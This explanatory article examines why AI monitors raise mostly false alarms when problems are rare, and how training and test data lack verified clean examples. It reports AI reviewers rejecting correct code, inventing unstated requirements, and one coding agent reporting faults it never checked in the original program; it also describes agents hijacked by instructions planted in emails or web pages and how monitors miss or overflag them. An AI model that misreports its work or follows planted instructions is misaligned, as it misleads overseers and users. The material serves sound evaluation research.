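# The shortage of "no problem" examples in the training data of AI monitors

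## What does a monitor do, and why are most of its alarms false when problems are rare?

An AI monitor is a model that reads a piece of code, a conversation or the log of another AI system and outputs a verdict on whether it contains a problem. The problem might be a bug, a request for help with a crime, or an AI agent that has strayed from its task. An agent is a language model that uses software tools to do things like run commands, query databases and send email. Some monitors are large language models that follow written instructions. Others are small statistical classifiers, or probes that read another model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes to produce its next word. Organisations use monitors mostly because there is too much material for people to read.

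Most of that material is fine. For example, a programmer might move a length check from three functions into a helper that all three call. The program behaves exactly as before, so the correct review has no comments, even though anyone reading just one of the functions would think a safety check had vanished.

Suppose a parent tells a chatbot that a two-year-old may have swallowed some paracetamol and asks how much is dangerous. A question about a child and a toxic dose is the sort of message misuse screening is meant to find, but the correct output here is still "no problem".

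The same situation arises with agents' logs. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space on a server. The log records four thousand deletions, two permission errors and a stop. All the deleted files were temporary and in the folder the user had named, and after the errors the agent left the protected files alone. A monitor checking this log for anomalies should report nothing.

All three inputs are clean cases, meaning that they contain no problem of the kind the monitor is meant to detect. A monitor can return either a flag or a null verdict, which means "nothing to report", and the null verdict is correct for a clean case. These three are also hard clean cases, because each resembles a problem. A verified clean case is one that somebody has checked and found to be clean, rather than one that nobody has complained about.

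### Four outcomes and four rates

A monitor can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | The input contains a problem | The input is clean |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags it | Correct flag (true positive) | False alarm (false positive) |
| The monitor returns a null verdict | Miss (false negative) | Correct null verdict (true negative) |

The base rate (π), also called prevalence, is the share of all inputs that contain a problem. Recall (R), also called sensitivity or the true positive rate, is the share of problem cases that the monitor flags. The false-alarm rate (F) is the share of clean cases that it flags. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flags that point to a real problem. "Positive" here always means that a problem is present, though some authors use it the other way round.

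Recall and the false-alarm rate each concern a single column of the table. Precision runs along the top row, so it mixes the two columns in whatever proportion the world supplies them. To see how, take N inputs. Of these, πN contain a problem, and the monitor flags πRN of them. The remaining (1 − π)N are clean, and the monitor flags (1 − π)FN of those by mistake. Divide the correct flags by all the flags, and N cancels:

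precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

This is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a flag given a problem into the probability of a problem given a flag. The same formula in terms of odds is easier to use in one's head:

precision / (1 − precision) = [π / (1 − π)] × (R / F)

The left side is the odds that a flag is right. Before the monitor runs, the odds of a problem are π to 1 − π. A flag multiplies them by R/F, and the monitor affects the result only through that ratio. If one input in a hundred contains a problem, the odds start at 1 to 99, so the monitor must flag problem cases at 99 times the rate it flags clean ones for half of its flags to be right.

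### A detector with 98% precision, and what happens to it

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested monitors for agents that fail silently, meaning they stop before the task is done, raise no error and sign off politely. The agent, a small Llama model, handled requests from simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The final state of the company's database determined whether a run had succeeded. One monitor adds up three signals: how far the agent's internal activations are from those in successful runs, how far its text is from the text in those runs, and whether any tool call returned an error. It flags a run when the sum passes a threshold, which Naagarajan and Streif set so that the monitor would flag about 10% of successful runs.

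At this setting the detector had a recall of 0.632 and a precision of 0.98. Precision stayed between 0.97 and 0.99 when the setting was tightened to 5% or one of the signals was used alone. But the agent had failed in 144 of the 165 runs (87%), so there were few good runs to flag by mistake, and almost any flag was going to be right. The high precision therefore doesn't show that the monitor could be left to run by itself.

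Naagarajan and Streif then put their own recall and false-alarm rates into the formula, using failure rates closer to those of a working product. The counts below show the same calculation for 1,000 runs.

| Share of runs that fail | Failed runs flagged, per 1,000 | Good runs flagged, per 1,000 | Precision at 10% false alarms | Precision at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87% (the test data) | 552 | 13 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
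| 5% | 32 | 95 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 6 | 99 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The detector is the same in every row. At a 1% failure rate, someone reading its flags reviews about sixteen good runs for every failed one. The stricter setting reduces the share of false flags, but it lowers recall to 0.576, and nine flags in ten are still false. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for human review, not replace it. Laksh Advani reached a similar conclusion about a different failure detector in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026). When that detector's threshold is set to flag one run in ten, half of its flags are false, which Advani considers good enough for deciding what a person reads first but not for acting without human review.

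A second result from Naagarajan and Streif shows that a precision figure can mean little without its base rate. They had a general-purpose language model, Mistral-Small-24B, read 660 transcripts and score each from 0 to 100 for whether the run had failed. It gave 640 of them a score of 100, including all 64 successful runs, so its false-alarm rate was 100%. Yet 576 of its 640 flags were correct, a precision of 0.90, because nine in ten runs had failed. A monitor that flags everything always has a precision equal to the base rate.

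The converted figures are also uncertain. The 10% false-alarm rate comes from only 21 successful runs, so it amounts to about two false alarms, and the true rate could easily be half or double that. If 1% of runs fail, this detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.6% for half its flags to be right. A single false alarm among 21 successful runs is already 4.8%, and no test of that size could establish a rate as low as 0.6%. Measuring it even reasonably well would take many hundreds of successful runs.

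### Axelsson's argument

The argument is older than language models and comes from intrusion detection, the automatic search of computer logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson made it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) and in a longer journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is ignoring the base rate when judging a probability. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

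For intrusion detection, Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations. It produces a million log records a day and has perhaps two attempted intrusions, each touching about ten records. If the records are grouped in tens, the site has 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. If the detector finds every intrusion and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. At a more realistic recall of 0.7, the share is 58%. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, which is still low, the site's one security officer gets a hundred false alarms a day and at most two real ones, a precision of about 2%.

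Axelsson was struck that precision depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate, while cutting recall from 1.0 to 0.7 barely changes it. A detector of rare events is therefore limited by how well it avoids false alarms on harmless ones. When problems are this rare, a verdict of "no problem" is almost always correct, even from a poor detector, so it is less informative than it sounds. Several of the detectors whose published results Axelsson reviewed had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high for this imaginary site, although a few came close to the rate it required.

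Axelsson assumed these base rates rather than measuring them. The claim about people was also partly a guess. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false, but nobody had run the experiment with security staff. The argument doesn't depend on either number, as long as the base rate of problems is much lower than the false-alarm rate.

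The 2000 version discusses a large test funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Detectors missed far more attacks when the attacks were new to them, but their false-alarm rates did not rise. Axelsson suspected that this was because only the attacks were new. The clean cases, here harmless background traffic, were of the same kind in training and testing, so the test would not have exposed a detector whose idea of normal traffic was much too narrow. Export restrictions kept Axelsson from getting the data to confirm this.

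### Why AUROC hides the effect

Although this has been known since 1999, many evaluations of monitors report AUROC instead of precision at a realistic base rate. Most monitors output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also produces more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen problem case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

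AUROC has the advantage of not depending on the choice of threshold. But it also doesn't depend on the base rate, because each axis of the plot is a rate within a single column of the outcome table. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns tools that predict violent crime, gives rough figures for the differences in precision this can hide. An AUROC of 0.70 corresponds to a precision of about 70% when half the people assessed go on to offend, 25% when a tenth do, and 10% when 3% do.

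The area also averages over the whole curve, including thresholds that nobody would use. When problems are rare, only the far left edge matters, where false alarms are few, and a curve can rise slowly there and still enclose a large area. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor that combines an agent's activations with its visible behaviour has an AUROC of 0.957 on one test set. With its false alarm rate capped at 5%, it flags 64% of the problem cases. If the rate were the full 5% and 1% of cases were problems, about one flag in nine would be right.

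*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) shows that two versions of a monitor can have nearly the same AUROC and recall but very different false alarm rates. A hijacked agent is one that has followed instructions an attacker planted in text it read, such as a web page or an email. One of the monitors tested, AlignmentCheck, is a prompt released by Meta that has a language model compare each of the agent's actions with what the user requested. The paper compares its results on Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model, and on Claude Sonnet 5.5. On recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of such attacks, the two versions had AUROCs of 0.930 and 0.934, and their recall was also nearly the same. But by the monitor's own rule for raising a flag, the Llama version flagged 17.3% of clean runs and the Claude version 3.8%.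 If 2% of runs were hijacked, precision would be 0.10 for the Llama version and 0.32 for the Claude version.

So a better model can help a lot, but two-thirds of its flags would still be false. The improvement also did not carry over to another benchmark, AgentDrift, where the Claude version flagged 31% of clean runs and had the lower precision of the two, 0.05 against 0.07. Part of the trouble may be the rule that a single flagged step flags the whole log. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, a clean log of twenty steps would have an 18% chance of being flagged.

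Abbasi and colleagues also trained their own detectors on AgentDrift. One detector, a simple statistical model that uses the agent's choice of tools and general behaviour, has an AUROC of 0.879. At a 2% attack rate, its precision is 0.076, or about twelve false alarms for every correct flag. It flagged 12% of AgentDrift's ordinary clean runs and 39% of its hard clean cases. With only ordinary clean runs in the mix, precision would be 0.117, and with only hard ones it would be 0.039. The formula alone does not show that a monitor's false-alarm rate depends on which clean cases are used to test it. A test set full of easy ones will make any monitor look better than it is.

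### Precision at a stated base rate

The obvious remedy is to measure recall and the false-alarm rate on a test set, choose a base rate that resembles actual use, and report the precision at that rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) reports this figure as Precision@π. It has 1,000 action sequences in matched ethical and unethical versions, and the monitor gets only the steps before anything overtly wrong happens. It sets the base rate, π, at 8%, an estimate of the share of malicious requests in real chatbot traffic. At that rate, a monitor that correctly classifies 90% of bad cases and 90% of good ones has a precision of 44%.

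Which monitor looks better depends on the measure. On the balanced benchmark, Google's Gemma3-27B has a slightly higher F1 score, which averages precision and recall, than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (0.839 against 0.815). At an 8% base rate, however, Gemma's precision is 0.35 and GPT-5.4's is 1.00. Gemma misses fewer unethical sequences, 14% against 31%, but it raises more false alarms, which barely lower its score on a balanced test set. By the benchmark's standard, an informative monitor has a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70%. None of the seven models in its main comparison met both criteria.

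*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for fabricated references in scientific papers, uses the same method at lower base rates. If 2% of references are fabricated, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct. By the odds formula, each flag only doubles the odds that something is wrong. Even the best tool produces four or five false alarms per correct flag at base rates of 1% to 2%. *HALLMARK* also states that the order of the tools is the same at every base rate. This is true when they are ordered by precision, because that order depends only on R/F, but the order by F1 can change, as the two models on *PreAct-Bench* show.

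Precision@π is clearly better than AUROC or raw precision from a lopsided test set, but it depends on a base rate that is often a guess. The 8% in *PreAct-Bench* comes from people's requests to chatbots, which the benchmark uses as a stand-in for misconduct by agents because nothing closer was available. The true figure for agents might be far lower. At a base rate of 1%, the monitor that was right 90% of the time would have a precision of 8%. Reporting results for a range of base rates would be better than using a single one.

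A precision of 1.00 means only that GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms on the clean sequences in the test; it could still raise some on others. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors, which works from the words in the log, flagged none of 825 clean runs. They rightly report its false-alarm rate as at most 0.4%, rather than zero, and its precision at a 2% attack rate as at least 0.77. These bounds hold only for clean runs like those in the benchmark, where clean and attacked runs came from different text templates that the detector could tell apart.

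All of these corrections depend on the false-alarm rate, which can be measured only on clean cases. Almost all the inputs a monitor receives in use are clean, but clean examples are often the scarcest kind in the data. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent monitors, in which attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. None of the eleven varied that share. Naagarajan and Streif's detector learns what normal looks like from successful runs alone, and they had 21 such runs.

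## Are clean examples really scarce in the data monitors learn from?

Anyone who runs a monitor has plenty of clean traffic, so a shortage of clean examples in a dataset comes from how the dataset was built. The shortage can take three forms. A dataset may have too few clean examples of any kind, which makes a false-alarm rate hard to measure. It may have plenty that nobody has checked, some of which will contain problems. Or its clean examples may all be easy, leaving out the harmless inputs that look most like problems.

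The kind of shortage depends on the field. Datasets of vulnerable code contain hundreds of thousands of clean functions, but almost nobody has checked them. Code review had a similar surplus of unchecked clean changes. Researchers discarded much of it, though a few recent benchmarks include checked ones. Data on agents is mainly short of hard clean cases, but it also has fewer ordinary clean runs than one would expect.

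### Agent logs

Much of the evidence on agents comes from Abbasi and colleagues, who audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or anomalous behaviour in agents' logs. They searched for studies up to September 2026 and warn that they may have missed some. Only eight of the eleven evaluations have a test set that mixes problem logs with clean ones. In six of those, attacks or anomalies make up between 39% and 50% of the main test set. In the other two, Skynet and MCPShield, they make up 16% and 86%.

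Only four studies reported a threshold-independent measure such as AUROC. Six didn't test on data from a second benchmark or source. Trajectory Guard was one that did, but its outside data contained only anomalies, so it could be used to measure recall but not the false-alarm rate.

A half-and-half test set is not a fault in itself, since the precision formula converts its results to any base rate. The number and kind of clean logs matter more. In AgentDojo's recorded runs, attacked runs far outnumber clean ones. A model typically runs each user task once without an attack and many times with different attacks planted in it, so more recording mostly adds attacked runs. Abbasi and colleagues ended up with 392 clean runs, 2,294 successful hijacks and 4,987 failed ones. Their filter made the imbalance worse by dropping every run with fewer than two tool calls, which removed 38% of the clean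 runs but only 3% of the successful hijacks.

Hard clean logs are even scarcer. In *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) compared fifteen existing resources for agent security. They judged that eleven had no hard clean cases, three had some that partly qualified, and one had a full set that was still unreleased as of September 2026. The comparison is a little unfair because several of the fifteen were designed to measure how often attacks succeed, not to test monitors.

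AgentDrift is an attempt to fill the gap. Llama 3.3 70B wrote its 12,536 short logs of agents working with email, bank accounts, websites, code and medical records. In one clean example that is hard to classify, a user asks the agent to summarize an email thread for some colleagues. The thread contains a request to forward a document to an audit address, and the summary mentions a $5,000 payment to a vendor. Both details look like signs of an attack, but the audit address belongs to the user's own company and the agent does only what the user asked. In a failed attack, the agent reads a planted instruction, explains why it won't follow it and finishes the task. Such a log counts as clean if the monitor is meant to detect hijacked agents, but not if it is meant to report attempted attacks.

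| Kind of log | Number in AgentDrift | Accepted by a language-model judge | Flagged by a statistical detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean | 4,000 | 90% | 12% |
| Hard clean | 1,500 | 0.4% | 39% |
| Failed attack | 1,500 | 38% | 22% |
| Successful attack | 5,536 | 15% | 77% |

The last column shows the simple statistical detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained on this data. Its precision was three times as high when the clean logs in the test were all ordinary as when they were all hard. By the formula, replacing all the ordinary clean logs with hard ones lowers precision as much as cutting the attack rate from 2% to about 0.6%. Evaluators argue about which attack rate to assume, but hardly anyone states what share of clean traffic is hard, and for most real systems nobody knows.

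The judge's column may explain why checked hard clean cases are so rare. Pinjari and Saint-Germain had Llama 3.3, the model that wrote the logs, use a checklist to judge whether each one was a good example with the right labels. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard clean logs, mostly because they contained suspicious content, which hard clean logs are supposed to contain. It also judged attacks poorly, though it often rejected those as unrealistic. Llama 3.3 is an old model, and a stronger one might do better. But automated checking failed worst on the cases that most needed it, so Pinjari and Saint-Germain read 1,200 logs themselves, only 200 of them hard clean cases, and found that 99.6% of the 1,200 were correctly labelled.

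The 1,500 hard clean logs are also repetitive. About three-quarters mention $5,000, and about as many mention an audit address at the user's company, probably because the model had only one worked example to imitate. Abbasi and colleagues found that the token "2026" appears in 74% of the ordinary clean logs used for training, 5% of the attacked ones and none of the hard clean ones. A monitor trained on this data could do well by learning such quirks without getting any better at recognising a harmless request in a real inbox.

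### Code review

Programmers propose changes to a shared program in a pull request, which others review before the changes go in. Most changes draw no comment. Li, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training*, collected changes from popular GitHub projects and labelled those with a comment as suspect and the rest as correct. The uncommented changes were two to three times as numerous, so they randomly discarded some to make the two groups equal in size. For a second task, writing review comments, they left out the uncommented changes entirely, so a model trained on that dataset gets no examples where the right output is no comment.

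*Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025) keeps the same division but defines the task as predicting whether a change will be accepted without comment. This definition is more accurate because a lack of comments is weak evidence that code is correct. The reviewer may have been in a hurry, trusted the author, or missed a bug.

*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from missed bugs, provides good evidence that reviewers miss them. The team started with real bug reports from open-source projects and the patches that fixed the bugs. For each patch, they searched the project's history for the pull request that had added the lines the patch removed. They dropped the bug if those lines came from more than one pull request, and used a language model to discard bugs that a careful reviewer could not have caught. They then reworded each bug report as the comment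 a reviewer should have made. This gave them 584 pull requests, of which they checked 174 by hand.

All of these bugs got through review and into the program. The pull requests had 41 comments on average, so many got plenty of attention. Under the 2022 labelling rule, the faulty lines would count as correct unless someone had commented on that part of the change.

Every item in CR-Bench was chosen for its bug, so the benchmark contains no clean changes and can't be used to measure how often a reviewer flags clean work. It also doesn't list every bug in a pull request, as Pereira and colleagues acknowledge, so a comment that misses the known bug may still be right. They had another model judge those comments. In one test of GPT-5.2, under 4% of the comments identified the known bug, but the judge rated 84% of them useful. The share of false alarms was either 16% or over 96%, depending on whether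 useful comments that miss the known bug count as false alarms.

Two other benchmarks do include clean changes. *Sphinx* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,500 pull requests, 250 of which have no bugs and call for the answer "No comment". These were added partly to keep models from becoming too critical. But they count for only a tenth of the overall score, so a model that comments on every pull request loses at most ten points out of a hundred.

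Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) took more trouble to verify the clean examples in *SWR-Bench*, which make up half of its 1,000 pull requests. They used twelve popular Python projects and left out pull requests without review comments. Gemini 2.5 Pro read each remaining discussion three times, looking for changes that reviewers had requested. If it found none in any reading, the pull request was provisionally clean. Zeng and colleagues then removed those containing a flaw that someone had fixed later, and chose clean ones of about the same size as the rest so that a tool could not tell the two groups apart by length. Finally, two of five graduate students checked each one.

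Even so, the students' main job was to check the labels that Gemini had drawn from the discussion. A clean label means that the reviewers asked for no real change and that no missed flaw came to light later. This is much stronger evidence of clean code than an absence of comments, but weaker than a fresh search of the code. Five hundred such cases are enough to measure a false-alarm rate of 5% to within about two percentage points, but very few to train a model on.

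### Vulnerability detection

Researchers usually build datasets of vulnerable functions from the commits, or saved code changes, that fixed known vulnerabilities. Any function that the fix changed counts as vulnerable. In the BigVul dataset, the other functions in the same files count as non-vulnerable. Devign, another popular dataset, takes its non-vulnerable functions from commits that fixed no vulnerability. *Are Latent Vulnerabilities Hidden Gems for Software Vulnerability Prediction?* (2024) uses a version of BigVul with 5,554 vulnerable functions and 151,801 non-vulnerable ones, so clean examples are not scarce in number.

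The datasets are large, but their labels are not very reliable. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) audited every function labelled vulnerable in BigVul and two similar datasets, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. An AI agent running on Claude Opus 5.0 rebuilt the old version of each program, tried to trigger the vulnerability, and compared the result with the fixed version.

| Dataset | Functions labelled vulnerable | Confirmed | Label wrong | Undecided or not measured |
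|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 10,900 | 40% | 43% | 16% |
| PrimeVul | 6,004 | 92% | 1% | 6% |
| DiverseVul | 18,945 | 56% | 11% | 34% |
| All three | 35,849 | 57% | 19% | 24% |

Wrong labels arise because a fix often changes functions that were never at fault. One fix to the compression library zstd changed four functions, and BigVul labels all four vulnerable. In three of them, the fix only added debugging messages. The agent made the fourth write past the end of a buffer but found no fault in those three, which are hard clean cases because they are harmless but closely tied to a real vulnerability.

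Zhang and Chen then took five detectors trained on the original labels and scored them against the corrected ones. Precision fell for all five on both BigVul and DiverseVul. On BigVul, the precision of LineVul, a small language model trained to classify functions, fell from 0.91 to 0.47 at the same threshold. Its recall stayed near 0.81, and its AUROC barely changed, from 0.965 to 0.960.

This fall is partly due to the base-rate effect, since the corrected data has fewer vulnerable functions. The rest comes from flags on relabelled functions, which used to count as correct and now count as false alarms. When Zhang and Chen left the relabelled functions out of the test, LineVul's precision was 0.76, which implies that about 70% of its false alarms on the corrected data were on relabelled functions. This is expected, because LineVul learned from labels that marked such functions as vulnerable.

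The corrections look fairly reliable. Two authors reviewed 581 of the agent's decisions without seeing its verdicts, and their conclusions supported 93% to 99% of the corrections, depending on the dataset. The agent agreed only moderately with two earlier sets of human labels for BigVul. Its Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.55 with one set and 0.36 with the other. However, the two sets of human labels also had a kappa of only 0.55 with each other.

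The audit covered only the vulnerable labels. The merged dataset that Zhang and Chen released has 521,701 functions labelled non-vulnerable. At most 6,774 of these, or 1.3%, have that label because the agent tested them. The rest keep their original labels.

Some of those labels are probably wrong too. *Are Latent Vulnerabilities Hidden Gems for Software Vulnerability Prediction?* traces known vulnerabilities back through each project's history to find earlier versions of the same function that already had the flaw. It found up to 519 of these among BigVul's non-vulnerable functions (0.3% of them) and up to 4,551 among Devign's (19%). The tracing is slightly unreliable, since 9 of 140 functions checked by hand did not have the flaw, but it also misses flaws that nobody has discovered. *When Less is Enough* (2023) cautiously treats every function not known to be vulnerable as unlabelled.

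Hard clean cases are easier to get here than in the other fields, because every fix produces a patched function nearly identical to the flawed one. PrimeVul includes such pairs, and according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), language models rarely judge both functions in a pair correctly. However, a patched function may still contain other flaws, and the fix itself may have failed. *Are Latent Vulnerabilities Hidden Gems for Software Vulnerability Prediction?* cites an earlier finding that 22% to 33% of bugs need more than one fix.

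### Why a clean label costs more

One failing input is enough to prove that a function has a fault, but proving that it has none requires showing that it works on every possible input, which testing can't do for most real code. In practice, a clean label means that somebody looked for faults and found none, so its reliability depends on how thorough the search was.

The rules that Zhang and Chen gave their agent show the difference. To confirm a vulnerability, the agent needed one reproducible failure that it could trace to the function. To overturn a label, it had to:

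- keep complete records of a real run;
- show that the function ran;
- save an attack input aimed at the suspected flaw;
- use a tool capable of detecting that kind of flaw;
- record how widely it had searched;
- compare the code it tested with the complete original function;
- show that the disputed line itself had run.

It also had to explain from the source code why the function was not at fault, for example because an existing check already handled the dangerous input. A failed attack alone was not enough, which is the main reason 22% of the functions ended up undecided.

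The audit cost about $60,000, or roughly $1.70 per function, and took the agent roughly 20 minutes per function. At that price, checking all 521,701 non-vulnerable functions would cost nearly $900,000. The real cost would probably be higher, because for each function labelled vulnerable, the agent could study a fix that showed what kind of flaw to look for and where. An ordinary function has no such fix, so the agent would have to search for every kind of flaw.

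Checking by hand is slow even when the question is narrow. Two researchers spent about 90 hours checking the 140 functions mentioned above, or nearly 40 minutes per function. They looked for one known flaw in each function and deliberately ignored any others.

Agents' logs have the same asymmetry. One hijacked step is enough to show that an attack succeeded, but a reader has to check every step before calling a log clean. This is quick in AgentDrift, where the average log has fewer than six steps. It would take far longer for an agent that has deleted four thousand files, because any of those deletions might have been a mistake.

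### Privacy

Real traffic is the obvious source of realistic clean cases, but most of it is private. Some companies have studied automated review on their own internal code. Zeng and colleagues call such studies valuable but say other researchers can't easily build on them, because the data is private and checking it by hand is too expensive. Their own benchmark uses open-source projects, as do the other review datasets above. Agents' logs are even more sensitive than code, since they can include emails, bank balances and patient records. AgentDrift's logs are all invented, and AgentDojo's come from a test environment.

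Privacy probably limits clean data more than problem data. A researcher can invent an attack, and if it works, it is real even if no one has used it before. An invented clean log is less useful because clean cases are supposed to show what people ordinarily do, and the researcher can only guess at that.

Companies that run chatbots can see what their users ordinarily do. But if they treat every conversation that nobody complained about as clean, they are again assuming that any problem would have been reported, and a proper check requires someone to read private conversations. The parent's question about paracetamol, for example, would make an excellent hard clean case for a misuse monitor, but it is also a record of a child's medical emergency. Outsiders mostly can't see such data, so they can't easily tell which of the three shortages affects the monitors trained on it.

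## How often do AI reviewers find fault with clean work?

In controlled tests, AI reviewers have flagged from 2% to over 90% of clean cases, depending on the model, the prompt and the kind of case. The best recent models flag a few percent of short programs that have passed careful checks. That is far fewer than older models flagged, but even this rate makes most flags false when problems are rare.

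Most of these tests pair a clean version of each task with a version that has a problem, and show the reviewer one at a time. Because both versions answer the same request, a reviewer can't do well just by judging the topic. The pairs also let the test measure both recall and the false-alarm rate.

### Asking for explanations and fixes

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested five models on over 700 short Python tasks from three public benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs). Each task has a written requirement, a correct program and a buggy program. The models had to judge whether a program met its requirement, without running it. Jin and Chen tried three prompts. The first required only a yes or no, the second also required an explanation, and the third required an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no.

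They treat correct code as the positive class, so what they call a false negative is a false alarm here, and what they call a false positive is a missed bug. These are the false-alarm rates on HumanEval's correct programs:

| Model | Yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
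| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

GPT-4o went from rejecting a quarter of the correct programs to rejecting nearly three-quarters. It caught few additional bugs, because with the yes-or-no prompt it already missed only 2.4% of HumanEval's bugs. On MBPP, its false-alarm rate rose from 35.9% to 87.9%.

The effect was much weaker in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mistral was an exception, because asking it to explain lowered its false-alarm rate on all three benchmarks, though it also missed more bugs on two of them. Asking it for a fix as well raised the rate above its starting level. In all fifteen combinations of model and benchmark, the third prompt produced more false alarms than the first. The exact figures are less reliable, because Jin and Chen give a second set of results for the third prompt, in which Claude's rate on HumanEval is 46% instead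 of 36%.

They also sorted 4,190 of these wrong rejections by the main reason the model gave. In 48.2% the model claimed a logic error, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In 14.1% it added a requirement that nobody had stated, in 13.2% it claimed an error at a boundary (such as "less than" where the code needed "at most"), and in 11.7% it misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so the models were mostly reporting bugs that, according to the benchmark, did not exist.

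Sometimes a model's explanation contradicted its verdict. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to check each model's answers for such contradictions. GPT-4o found 61 in its own answers, and in 93% of them it had rejected a program that its explanation described as correct.

### Newer models

In November 2026, Farrag (*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, 2026) repeated Jin and Chen's experiment with six small current models from six companies, using the original programs and scoring. The models rejected 14.9% of the correct programs when asked for yes or no and 20.3% when also asked for an explanation and a fix, compared with averages of 41.9% and 60.7% for Jin and Chen's five models. The false-alarm rate is about a third of what it was, but the longer prompt still multiplies it by about 1.4. Farrag also changed the sampling settings and the method of accessing the models, so better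 models may not account for the whole improvement.

Farrag then dropped programs whose labels failed a check against stronger tests, and added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks. On this cleaner set, false-alarm rates with the longest prompt ran from 5.2% for GLM 5.3 Flash to 27.4% for GPT-6 Luna. Larger models seem to raise fewer false alarms. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. The six small models missed only about 1% of the buggy programs with either prompt.

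A reviewer that could run code still raised false alarms. Farrag gave the HumanEval programs to a coding agent, GPT-6.2 Astra, that had permission to run Python. It caught all 157 buggy programs but also rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18%), about twice the average rate for the six small models on the same benchmark. The agent ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews and rejected the program in all 171. In 168 of those, it wrote a corrected version and ran only that, so it never checked whether the original program had the fault it reported.

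AI reviewers of hardware designs also raised false alarms more often than they missed bugs. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), 12 models reviewed 114 pairs of short modules in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Simulation had confirmed which module in each pair worked, and most of the bugs were real mistakes by code-writing models. Together, the 12 models raised 325 false alarms and missed bugs 59 times. The table shows seven of the models, with precision calculated for a base rate of 1%.

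| Model | False-alarm rate | Missed bugs | Precision if 1% of modules are buggy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 0.9% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.4% | 2.6% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 0.0% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% | 2% |

GPT-4.1 looks slightly better than Claude Haiku 5.5 if only missed bugs are counted, even though GPT-4.1 rejects most correct modules. Haiku's 1.8% false alarm rate is based on only two false alarms in 114, so its true rate could be as high as 6%. The models made mistakes similar to those in Jin and Chen's test. They misapplied rules of the language, invented requirements about timing or resets, and objected to legal syntax.

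Rejecting too much also makes recall look better than it is. Llama 3.3 flagged 74% of the buggy modules, but it identified the actual defect in only 41%. It gave a vague or wrong reason for the other buggy modules it flagged.

Mahmud's results also help explain why asking for explanations did harm in the earlier test. Jin and Chen's longer prompts asked for the verdict first, so the explanation came too late to change it. When Mahmud had models reason before giving a verdict, the weaker ones raised far fewer false alarms, and GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. Asking for the same reasoning after the verdict did not help.

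### Repaired code

The programs in these tests are short, and many of the bugs are artificial. Real security fixes are harder to judge, because a repaired function usually still contains the operation that made the original dangerous.

In *MultiVer*, Rajan (2026) tested a vulnerability detector made of four agents built on Claude Opus 4.5. One agent looks for security flaws, one for ordinary errors, one for slow code and one for poor style. The detector flags code if either of the first two raises a warning. The test used 100 Python samples with a known vulnerability and 102 samples that developers had repaired. The detector missed 18 of the 100 vulnerable samples and flagged 86 of the 102 repaired ones.

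Its precision was therefore 48.8%, and 49.5% of the samples were vulnerable. Picking samples at random would have done just as well. Two other settings were hardly better:

| Setting | Vulnerable samples flagged | Repaired samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.7% | 85.0% |
| Without looking up similar known examples | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| Weighted vote of the four agents | 37.7% | 35.3% |

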